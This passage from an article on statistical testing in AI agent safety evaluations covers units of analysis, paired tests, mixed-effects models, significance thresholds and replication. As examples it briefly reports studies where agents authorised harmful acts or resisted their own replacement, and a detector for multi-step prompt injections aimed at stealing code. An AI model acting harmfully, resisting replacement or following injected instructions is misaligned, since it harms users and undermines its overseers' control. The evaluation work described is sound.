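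The subordinate agent authorised the harmful act in 63.0% of runs and the virtuous agent in 8.5%. On a prompt about a payroll deduction, the rates were 70.7% and 4.1%, with a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁷. This p-value is valid because runs within one prompt are independent draws, but it applies only to that prompt.

For the pooled result, Del Pinal and colleagues counted each prompt once, since ten prompts "are not 2,460 independent observations". They tested the ten differences between the two agents and obtained a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. A naive test on all the runs would have given a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Both tests support the same conclusion because the subordinate agent did worse on every prompt, by 29 to 67 points.

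Another comparison in the same study shows how a single prompt can mislead. A third version of the model was trained with instructions to be virtuous but no detailed description of virtue. It was unsafe more often than the fully trained virtuous agent on the payroll prompt (9.3% against 4.1%, p = 0.016) and less often on a prompt about a drug launch (37.1% against 48.3%, p = 0.013). Over all ten prompts, the rates were 8.7% and 8.5% (p = 0.91). A team that used only the payroll prompt could have reported that the third version was significantly less safe, and a team that used only the drug launch prompt could have reported the opposite.

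Even careful researchers can find it difficult to choose the right unit. In a separate test of self-preservation, Del Pinal and colleagues ran 48 prompts ten times each and again treated the prompt as the unit. The virtuous agent resisted decisions such as its own replacement in 57.3% of runs and the subordinate agent in 32.7% (p = 8.3 × 10⁻¹²). But the 48 prompts consist of six scenarios, each with eight different statements of the agent's goal, so prompts from the same scenario may also resemble one another. Counting each scenario once and running the same kind of test on the six differences gives a p-value of about 0.0008. That is still strong evidence, but the p-value is about 100 million times larger than the published one.

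### Four models on three tasks

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, warns that many agent evaluations would count four models run on three tasks as a sample of twelve. The four runs of each task share that task's structure, so such a study has only three independent observations. Corll calls this mistake *pseudo-replication*, a term Hurlbert introduced in a 1984 ecology paper on field experiments.

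Corll ran into this problem while testing a detector for prompt injections that an attacker spreads thinly over many steps. Only three suitable tasks were available for one type of attack, the theft of a code repository. The planned test would have ranked these tasks and six harmless controls by how strongly the detector reacted. All three attacks would rank above all six controls by chance once in 84 times, so the p-value couldn't be lower than about 0.012. Counting extra model runs as separate observations, for a total of twelve attack observations against the same six controls, would lower that minimum to one in 18,564, or about 0.00005. The test could then produce p < 0.001, even though three tasks are too few to support that claim.

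Corll reported the result without a significance test and proposes that papers state which unit they treat as independent. This would take one sentence and let readers check the number of units against the p-value.

### To what population does the result extend?

The right unit depends on what the team wants to draw a conclusion about. In the constructed example, the team might only want to know whether the guardrail would win again if the same 100 tasks were rerun. Statisticians would then treat the tasks as *fixed effects*, meaning that the claim covers only these tasks. The only remaining source of chance is the variation between runs of a task, and the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

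More often, the team wants to make a claim about attacks of this kind in general. The tasks are then *random effects*, a sample from a larger population, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty to the result. The paired p-value of 0.005 applies to this claim. The naive p-value of 0.00026 applies to neither claim, because it is calculated without grouping runs by task.

The same choice arises for everything else that varies in an evaluation, including the model and the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies how this choice affects rankings on 22 agent benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly cover capabilities such as programming and web navigation, but the reasoning applies to safety benchmarks too. The paper calculates a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences relevant to the claim. A coefficient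 of 1 means the ranking is perfectly dependable, and 0 means it is pure noise.

On the nine benchmarks for which they report benchmark-by-benchmark figures, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. For rankings of the underlying models, it was only 0.148 to 0.841. Both ranges come from the same runs. Their formula for ranking models explains the difference:

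reliability = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(rest)/(T × S) ].

T is the number of tasks, S is the number of scaffolds and each V is a variance. V(model) measures lasting differences between models, V(model × task) measures how far some models suit particular tasks, and V(model × scaffold) measures how far some models suit particular scaffolds.

For someone who wants to know which model is better in general, variance from how well a model happens to suit a particular scaffold is noise, so it belongs only in the coefficient's denominator. It counts as signal for someone who will deploy that exact combination, so it also goes in the numerator and the coefficient rises.

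The formula also shows why more tasks helped so little. As T grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink towards zero, but the scaffold term does not, and these benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising the projected reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because there were so few scaffolds. For example, the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

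In the constructed example, the 40 extra tasks would strengthen a claim about the guardrail's effect on one agent. They would add little support for a claim that it protects language-model agents in general, because the team tested it on a single backbone model in a single scaffold. Suppose the team adds two more backbone models and finds improvements of 14, 10 and 6 points across the three. If these are the only models of interest, the task remains the unit of analysis and the p-value could be very small. If they are meant to represent all models, the team has three observations, and a test on them gives a p-value of about 0.05, however many tasks it used. Even that p-value is probably too low, because all three models were tested on the same tasks.

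Random effects also assume that the sample resembles the population, and no formula can guarantee that it does. Researchers write attack tasks or generate them from templates, rather than drawing them at random from all the attacks that an agent will meet, and they choose backbone models that are popular or cheap. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for a conclusion about deployment. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent what the system will face in use, and good performance must carry over to inputs outside the test.

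Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked this directly for their flight-delay task. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006. When the researchers scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained.

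## Which statistical test fits safety outcomes?

The choice of test depends mainly on whether both systems faced the same tasks and whether each outcome is a safe/unsafe label, an average over several runs or a graded score. In a simple hypothetical case, a team runs 100 attack tasks once without a guardrail and once with one. The agent is unsafe on 30 tasks without the guardrail and on 20 with it.

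### Unpaired counts: Fisher's exact test

If the two systems had faced different tasks, or if a paper published only the totals, the z-test from the constructed example would give a p-value of 0.10. *Fisher's exact test* uses the same counts without the normal approximation and gives 0.14. This is the probability that a random division of the 200 runs into two groups of 100 would split the 50 unsafe runs at least as unevenly as 30 to 20.

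The two p-values differ partly because Fisher's test is conservative, so it produces fewer false positives than the threshold allows and misses more real improvements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that confidence intervals based on Fisher's test are too wide, especially in small samples. The larger problem is that Fisher's test ignores pairing. Both systems faced the same 100 tasks, so the team can do better with a paired test.

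### Paired safe/unsafe outcomes: McNemar's test

To use pairing, the team sorts the tasks by what happened with each system:

| | Unsafe with guardrail | Safe with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without protection | 16 | 14 |
| Safe without protection | 4 | 66 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 18 tasks on which the systems disagree. The guardrail fixed 14 of these and broke 4. The terms "fixes" and "breaks" come from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which illustrates the test with 20 cases, including 8 fixes, 1 break and 11 agreements that the test excludes.

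If the guardrail made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b fixes and c breaks, the exact two-sided p-value, as *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives it, is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 14 against 4, the sum is (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 262,144, and doubling it gives 0.031.

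Readers can't work out the paired p-value from the rates of 30% and 20%, because those rates fit other patterns of disagreement too. If the systems disagreed on only 10 tasks, all in the guardrail's favor, the p-value would be 2/1,024, or 0.002. If their failures were unrelated, the team would expect about 24 fixes and 14 breaks, which would give a p-value of 0.14, the same as with Fisher's test.

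*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 tasks for coding agents, reports for every pair of configurations how many tasks each solved that the other failed. In three comparisons, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that the other configuration failed, while the other configurations solved 8, 7 and 5 tasks that Claude failed. The p-values were 0.024, 0.013 and 0.003 before correction for the number of comparisons. In a fourth comparison, the counts were 23 and 1, and the p-value was below 0.001.

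The exact McNemar test excludes tasks on which both systems have the same outcome, so 14 fixes and 4 breaks give a two-sided p-value of 0.031 whether the benchmark has 100 tasks or 10,000. With 10,000 tasks, the net improvement would be only 0.1 percentage points.

McNemar's test comes in several versions, which can disagree about whether a result passes a threshold:

| Test | 14 fixes, 4 breaks | 10 fixes, 0 breaks |
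|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 0.031 | 0.0020 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.019 | 0.00098 |
| McNemar, chi-square | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| McNemar, chi-square with continuity correction | 0.034 | 0.0044 |
| z-test on paired differences | 0.016 | 0.00091 |
| Fisher's exact test (ignores pairing) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. The chi-square versions replace the coin-toss calculation with a normal approximation, and the continuity correction first reduces the difference between fixes and breaks by one. With 10 fixes and no breaks, only the mid-p version and the z-test in the table give p < 0.001.

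*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the false-positive rates of four versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.05. The exact version's rate never rose above 3.7%, and the mid-p version's stayed just below 5%. The plain chi-square version's rate went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions because they lose power. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, still uses the continuity-corrected version.

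*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends mid-p for pass/fail data. It introduces evalstats, a software package whose default methods are based on simulated AI evaluations. In simulations with artificial pass/fail data, mid-p detected a real difference 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the exact version.

Both studies tested mid-p at a threshold of 0.05, so they provide little evidence about how it behaves at 0.001. The exact version has somewhat less power, but its false-positive rate can't exceed the threshold, whatever the threshold is, so it is the safer basis for a claim of "p < 0.001".

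### Task averages: the sign-flip permutation test

McNemar's test needs a single outcome per task for each system, but the constructed example has five runs per task. Entering all 500 pairs of runs would repeat the mistake of treating runs of one task as independent. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, takes a majority vote over three runs of each question before applying the test. For safety outcomes, a majority vote discards a lot of information. A task on which the agent is unsafe in two of five runs would count as safe, and a guardrail that cut unsafe runs from five to three would show no improvement.

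A *sign-flip permutation test* keeps the averages. The team subtracts the guarded agent's unsafe-action rate on each task from the baseline's. If the guardrail had no effect, the "baseline" and "guardrail" labels would be interchangeable within each task, so each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one.

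Suppose there are five tasks with five runs each, and the guardrail prevents 3, 2, 2 and 1 unsafe runs on four of them but adds 1 on the fifth, for a net reduction of 7. The five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, and six of these give a total of at least 7 or at most −7, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

In the full constructed example, with the correlations assumed earlier, this test would give a p-value of about 0.007, close to the 0.005 from the normal approximation. With one run per task, it is identical to McNemar's exact test. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, uses both, applying McNemar's exact test to yes-or-no outcomes and a paired permutation test to per-case averages when the baseline ran with five random seeds.

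A hundred tasks have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, so a computer draws some of them at random. If b of w distinct random combinations give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula and credits it to Phipson and Smyth. With 999 combinations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a team needs at least 1,000 to write "p < 0.001". Many programs calculate b/w instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) estimates that most published permutation p-values are too low by about 1/w. That hardly matters at p = 0.04, but a p-value reported as 0.001 from 1,000 combinations should be about 0.002.

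The units that the test flips have to be independent, so the signs of tasks that paraphrase one attack must flip together.

### Graded scores: Wilcoxon's signed-rank test

Some evaluations grade harm on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, instead of labeling runs safe or unsafe. *Wilcoxon's signed-rank test* takes the difference between the guardrail's score and the baseline's on each task, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by absolute size. It adds up the ranks of the tasks on which the guardrail did worse. The p-value is the share of all possible ways to assign plus and minus signs to the ranks that give a sum at least as extreme.

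Suppose a guardrail does better than its baseline on five of six tasks, and the six differences all vary in size. If the one loss is the smallest difference, its rank is 1 and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.06. If the loss is the largest difference, its rank is 6 and the p-value is 0.44. McNemar's exact test uses only the direction of each difference, so its p-value is 0.22 in both cases.

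Wilcoxon's signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, so it doesn't account for how much larger the largest difference is than the rest. Suppose a guardrail reduces harm by 1, 2, 3, ..., 11 points on 11 tasks and increases it by 80 points on a twelfth. Average harm rises by just over a point, but the test gives a p-value of 0.034 in the guardrail's favor. This weakness is serious when one disaster matters more than many small improvements, so a paper that uses the test should also report the average and the worst cases.

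Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon's test for graded scores because it controlled false positives well in simulations and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The paired t-test did about as well. On simulated 1-to-5 ratings, the false-positive rates were 4.1% for Wilcoxon's test and 4.7% for the t-test, and the power was 47% and 49%, respectively. When an LLM judge assigns the scores, its biases need a separate correction.

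### The smallest p-value each design can produce

Tests that count combinations have a lowest possible p-value, which depends on the number of units and not on how large the improvement is.

| Test (two-sided) | Smallest possible p-value | Needed for p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 2/2ⁿ, for n disagreements | 11 disagreements, all one way |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1/2ⁿ | 10 disagreements, all one way |
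| Sign-flip or Wilcoxon | 2/2ⁿ, for n nonzero differences | 11 differences, all one way |
| Fisher's exact test | 2/C(2n, n), for n runs per system | 7 runs per system, all unsafe against none |

A few breaks quickly raise the number of fixes a guardrail needs. For a p-value below 0.001 on the exact McNemar test, a guardrail with one break needs 14 fixes, and one with four breaks needs 21.

Researchers often repeat a whole experiment with five random seeds and compare the five results. Five differences have only 32 possible sign combinations, so the p-value of a two-sided sign-flip test can't go below 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses even the 0.05 threshold. A t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. It can give much smaller p-values from the same five differences because it assumes they are normally distributed.

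Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a t-test this way in *The Trace Is the State*. They trained a team of two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems, five times with their method and five times with the stronger of two rival methods. Their method scored 8.28 percentage points higher on the MATH500 benchmark (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08), with p < 0.001 after correcting for tests on four benchmarks. The interval implies a difference of about 29 standard errors and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00001.

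The means were 82.8% and 74.5%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 points, so every run of the new method must have beaten every run of the rival. Even so, an unpaired permutation test on all ten scores would give p = 2/252, or about 0.008. There is little reason to doubt that the new method was better on this benchmark, but "p < 0.001" depends on assuming that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are far too few to check that.

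The very small p-values from the study by Del Pinal and colleagues are likewise only as reliable as the assumption behind them. On their ten prompts, a sign-flip test would give 0.002, the lowest value it can reach, instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. On their six self-preservation scenarios, it can't go below 0.031.

### Tasks, runs and models together: mixed-effects models

The tests described so far compare two systems on one set of units. An evaluation with 100 tasks, five runs and several backbone models produces results grouped by task, run and model. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes typical evaluation data as repeated runs of items that are grouped into subdomains and domains, often with several models attempting the same tasks. It has released a Bayesian framework called HiBayES for such data.

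A *mixed-effects model* takes every run as a row of data, labeled with its task, backbone model and safety system. For safe/unsafe outcomes, a simple version is

log-odds of an unsafe run = a + b × guardrail + task effect + model effect.

The odds are the probability of an unsafe run divided by the probability of a safe one. "Guardrail" is 1 if the guardrail was on and 0 if it was off, so b measures its effect. The task and model effects are random effects. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a Mobility Engineering Tech article on defense testing, describes these as group-wide deviations from a grand mean. For example, a task with a crude scam email would have a strongly negative effect because the agent is rarely unsafe on it. The software estimates b and the spread of the random effects together, then tests whether b differs from zero.

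Besides a p-value, such models provide estimates of how difficult each item is and how much of the variance comes from each source, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The coefficient b is harder to interpret than a difference in rates because the same b changes the rate by different amounts on different tasks. A value of −0.54 multiplies the odds of an unsafe run by 0.58. This lowers the rate of unsafe runs from 30% to 20% on one task, from 90% to 84% on another, and from 2% to 1.2% on a third.

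The simple version also assumes that the guardrail changes the log-odds equally on every task and for every backbone model. If it blocks email scams well and file deletions badly, the standard error of b will be too small. Letting the guardrail's effect vary by task and by backbone model fixes this but requires more data. Three backbone models are too few to estimate how much backbone models vary, and the fitting procedure can fail if the agent is always safe or always unsafe on many tasks. Arawjo notes that statistical models like this are hard to fit to small samples. For one guardrail on one agent, a sign-flip test on task averages is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions.

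### Normal approximations and bootstraps in small samples

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. To compare two models, he uses the z-test on paired differences, which is in the table of tests above. For 10 fixes and no breaks, that test gave a p-value of 0.00091, less than half the exact p-value.

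Bowyer and colleagues tested how well such approximations work when samples are small. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known success rates, and counted how often confidence intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. If a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

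Bowyer and colleagues advise against these methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, but deliberately set no fixed cutoff. They prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible success rates and narrow it using the data. For a single success rate, they also recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable in small samples.

The disagreement with Miller is about small benchmarks. His argument assumes a large number of questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. But many agent safety benchmarks have 100 tasks or fewer, and applying Miller's formulas to them tends to overstate certainty.

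Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, even though the bootstrap redraws the tasks at random instead of assuming a normal distribution. In simulations of paired safe/unsafe data, nominal 95% intervals from the basic bootstrap contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. Those simulations deliberately included extreme cases, such as differences that almost all go one way. On samples from real benchmarks the figures were 83% and 95.5%, so the intervals are least reliable with a few dozen tasks or fewer. Miller also sees little need for the bootstrap, because he considers the central limit theorem sufficient for a simple average over many questions.

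For paired safe/unsafe outcomes, Arawjo instead recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary fix and one imaginary break to the data before applying a formula based on the normal distribution. With 14 fixes and 4 breaks in 100 tasks, the interval runs from 1.4 to 18.2 percentage points. In Arawjo's simulations, its worst-case coverage was 92%, against 89% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired data.

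### One-sided and two-sided tests

The p-values so far are two-sided, meaning they count surprising results in either direction. A *one-sided test* counts only results in the direction the team predicted, here fewer unsafe runs with the guardrail. This halves the p-value for the exact McNemar test. With 14 fixes and 4 breaks it falls from 0.031 to 0.015, and with 10 fixes and no breaks it falls from 0.002 to just under 0.001. The smallest possible p-value for a sign-flip test on five seeds falls from 0.0625 to 0.031, which is below 0.05.

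A team can justify a one-sided test if it chose the direction before seeing any data and would treat a harmful guardrail the same way as a useless one. Few safety teams should treat them the same way, because some defenses make matters worse, as Spotlighting did in the tests by Wen and colleagues. A one-sided test for improvement would return a large p-value for either kind of defense, so it can't identify a harmful one.

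If a team looks at the results and then runs a one-sided test in whichever direction they point, it doubles its false-positive rate, so a threshold of 0.05 produces false positives in up to 10% of evaluations of useless guardrails. When a paper doesn't say whether its test was one-sided or two-sided, readers can work it out from the disagreement counts and the p-value. For example, if a paper reports 14 fixes, 4 breaks and p = 0.015 from an exact McNemar test, the test was one-sided.

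## How much does a p-value below 0.001 prove?

A threshold such as 0.001 is a convention, not a natural boundary between luck and a real effect. The statisticians who developed significance testing disagreed about what a threshold is for.

Ronald Fisher, who read the p-value as graded evidence, suggested 0.05 as a limit in 1925 because it was convenient. *Null hypothesis significance testing* quotes the passage, which says that 0.05 corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2". He also cut Karl Pearson's long tables of p-values down to a few selected values, probably in part for copyright reasons, and *Statistical significance* describes how those values came to matter more than others. *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) quotes him as willing to use a limit of 0.02 or 0.01 instead. Whatever the limit, he considered a fact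 established only if well-designed experiments rarely failed to produce a p-value below it.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated alpha as an error rate fixed in advance, and wanted researchers to choose it by weighing the consequences of a false positive against those of a false negative. They never recommended one threshold for everyone, according to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*. With alpha at 0.05, p-values of 0.04 and 0.00026 lead to the same decision with the same error rate.

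If a team would have announced any result below 0.05, its false-positive rate (alpha) is 5%, even when it reports "p < 0.001". Hubbard and Bayarri consider the p-value and alpha incompatible. Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, sees less of a conflict. He notes that a standard textbook on the Neyman–Pearson approach recommends reporting the p-value as well as the decision, and that Fisher sometimes reported only that a result had passed the 1% level. For Senn, the Fisher and Neyman–Pearson schools differ over whether the researcher is drawing an inference or making a decision.

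### A lower threshold, a justified one or none

Wasserstein and Lazar quote the statistician George Cobb's observation that colleges teach the 0.05 threshold because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. In its 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association advises against basing any conclusion or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It lists several alternatives, including Bayesian methods, but doesn't choose among them.

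In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed lowering the default threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". One of their arguments is that a lower threshold reduces the share of significant results that are false. Suppose 100 of 1,100 new guardrails work, and every evaluation is large enough to detect the ones that do. The evaluations then produce 100 true positives. At a threshold of 0.05, the 1,000 useless guardrails produce 50 false positives, so a third of the significant results are false. At 0.005 there are 5 false positives (about 5% of the significant results), and at 0.001 there is 1 (about 1%).

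They also cite replication projects, in which other researchers repeated published experiments. In psychology, 50% of the findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, though these come from only 16 studies.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that a p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but object to replacing one universal threshold with another. About half of the psychology findings with p-values below 0.005 still failed to replicate, so weak thresholds can't be the whole problem. Nobody knows what share of tested hypotheses is true, which makes the false-positive calculation uncertain. Stricter thresholds also require more data. Keeping 80% power takes about 70% more data at 0.005 than at 0.05, and about 118% more at 0.001 by the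 same formula. Lakens and colleagues worry that this would leave less money for replications. They want researchers to choose alpha before collecting data and to defend the choice, ideally by comparing the harm a false positive would do with the harm a false negative would do.

If runs were independent, the evaluation in the constructed example would have 96% power at a threshold of 0.05 and 64% at 0.001. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such evaluations and half of the guardrails work. At 0.05, it gets 25 false positives and misses 20 working guardrails. At 0.001, it gets at most about one false positive but misses 180 working guardrails. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a false positive does more than about six times as much harm as a missed improvement. If only one guardrail in ten works, the stricter threshold avoids 44 false positives and misses 32 more working guardrails, so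 it is worthwhile even if the two errors are equally harmful.

*Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) proposes that significance thresholds should no longer be the default. Researchers would treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it with other evidence, such as whether there is a plausible mechanism. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects that this would leave decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods. Both have a point about guardrails. A developer deciding whether to install a guardrail needs a cut-off, which can depend on costs and the size of the benefit, but a reader who only wants to know how strong the evidence is doesn't need a cut-off.

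### From a p-value to odds

The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the result if the guardrail works, divided by the probability of the same result if the guardrail does nothing. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the odds, before the evaluation, that the guardrail works gives the odds afterwards.

The Bayes factor depends on how large the effect would be if there were one, which nobody knows. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoid this problem by calculating a limit. If the guardrail does nothing, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1 everywhere. If it works, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues describe this with the density

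f(p) = ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1.

The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values crowd towards zero. Since the density under the null hypothesis is 1, f(p) is itself the Bayes factor in favor of an effect. For any observed p-value below about 0.37, it is largest when ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting that value gives

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p).

For p = 0.001, ln p is −6.91, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.001 × 6.91 = 0.0188 and the largest Bayes factor is 53. The table also shows the smallest remaining chance that the guardrail has no effect, for two starting odds.

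| p-value | Odds of a real effect rise by at most | Chance of no effect, starting from even odds | Chance of no effect, starting from odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 times | at least 29% | at least 79% |
| 0.005 | 14 times | at least 7% | at least 39% |
| 0.001 | 53 times | at least 2% | at least 14% |
| 0.00026 | 171 times | at least 0.6% | at least 5% |

The last row is the naive p-value from the constructed example. Accounting for repeated runs and pairing the tasks raises the p-value to about 0.005 and lowers the limit from 171 to 14.

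Starting odds of 1 to 9 mean that one guardrail in ten works. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, cites an estimate of 1 to 9 for epidemiology, and Benjamin and colleagues use about 1 to 10 for psychology. Such odds are probably too pessimistic when a guardrail is compared with an unprotected agent. For example, all five defences that Zheng and colleagues tested on AgentDojo reduced attack success. Low odds are more reasonable when the claim is that a guardrail beats the best existing one.

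The limit of 53 can be exceeded, because it assumes that p-values from working guardrails follow a density of this kind. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates odds of almost 100 to 1 for p = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment. If one hypothesis in ten is true, those odds leave an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 14%. Sellke warns that the limit may also fail when researchers run formal tests only after promising preliminary results, as developers of guardrails often do. But Sellke's rule of thumb puts the typical Bayes factor at three-quarters of the limit, or about 40 at p = 0.001, which would leave an 18% chance of no effect.

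How much a p-value proves also depends on whether "no effect" is a serious possibility. Senn imagines two people who both think a treatment has a 50% chance of helping. The first believes that a treatment that doesn't help will have no effect, and the second believes that it may do harm. After the same marginally positive trial, the first can end up 95% sure that the treatment is useless and the second 95% sure that it helps. The first person thinks a useless treatment could easily produce a small positive result by chance. The second expected an unhelpful treatment to produce negative results, so even a small positive one suggests to them that the treatment helps.

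A guardrail that checks tool calls against a list has no effect if none of the attacks uses a listed call. But a defence that rewrites the agent's input, as Spotlighting does, will almost certainly change the unsafe-action rate a little, so the useful question is whether the rate rose or fell. If improvements and setbacks of every size seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that an apparent improvement is really a setback is half the two-sided p-value, or 0.05% at p = 0.001.

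### The same p-value from 100 cases and from 50,000

The table of odds leaves out the size of the improvement, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the p-value. A two-sided p-value reaches 0.001 when the difference is 3.29 standard errors. If the unsafe-action rates of the two systems average 20%, and each system faces n independent cases, the smallest difference that reaches 0.001 is

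3.29 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/n).

| Independent cases per system | Smallest difference for p = 0.05 (points) | Smallest difference for p = 0.001 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 19 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A team needs four times as many independent cases to halve the smallest detectable difference. If 500 runs contain only as much information as 147 independent ones, as in the constructed example before pairing, a difference must be about 15 points, rather than 8.3, to be significant at 0.001.

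At exactly p = 0.001, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 8 to 29 points with 100 cases per system and from 0.3 to 1.3 points with 50,000. The improvement in the small evaluation is probably useful, though its size is very uncertain. The large evaluation gives a much more precise estimate, but of an improvement that may be too small to justify using the guardrail.

Very large samples also make the test sensitive to effects too small to matter. Sellke and colleagues use "exactly no effect" as an approximation for "an effect too small to matter", which, according to a calculation they cite, works if the effect is less than a quarter of a standard error. That limit is about 0.6 percentage points with 500 independent cases per system but only 0.06 points with 50,000, so in the larger sample the approximation fails for a guardrail that lowers the rate by a trivial 0.2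 points.

### Would the result happen again?

Suppose an evaluation gives p = 0.001, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.29, and the guardrail's true effect equals the observed one. In an identical evaluation with new tasks, the z-score would vary around 3.29 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of reaching p = 0.001 again is therefore only 50%. The chance of reaching p = 0.05, which takes a z-score of 1.96, is about 91%.

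The 91% figure treats the observed effect as the true effect, which is uncertain in practice. If every effect size seemed equally plausible before the first evaluation, the figure falls to about 83%. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) compares the two calculations. Both give a 50% chance of reaching 0.05 again when the original p-value is 0.05, but the chance rises faster under the first as the original p-value shrinks.

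Replication rates in published research are lower still. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates the chance that a same-sized replication would be significant at the 0.05 level in the same direction. In experimental economics, the estimated chance was 25% for an original p-value of 0.05 and 40% for 0.01. An 80% chance required an original p-value below 0.00006. These estimates predicted the results of actual replications better than prediction markets did.

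They attribute the low rates to small studies and to the *winner's curse*, the tendency of results that pass a threshold to overstate the true effect. The winner's curse would affect the constructed example too. If the guardrail's true effect were 5 points and the runs were independent, an evaluation with 500 runs per system would produce a p-value below 0.001 in the guardrail's favor only about 7% of the time, and the observed improvement in those cases would average about 10 points.

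Senn argues that a 50% chance of repeating a result doesn't show that p-values exaggerate the evidence, as many people think it does. If half of a long series of trials reached 0.05, he says, together they would be convincing evidence, since a useless treatment would reach it only 5% of the time. And if a small p-value almost guaranteed another one, the second experiment would add almost nothing, because its result would be nearly certain in advance. Mayo (2025), in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values*, reprints Senn's letter and argues that this criticism of p-values relies on concepts foreign to both Fisher's approach and Neyman and Pearson's.

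A failed replication is also weaker evidence against a finding than it seems. For a finding in experimental economics with p = 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because replications with the same sample size often fail even when the effect is real.

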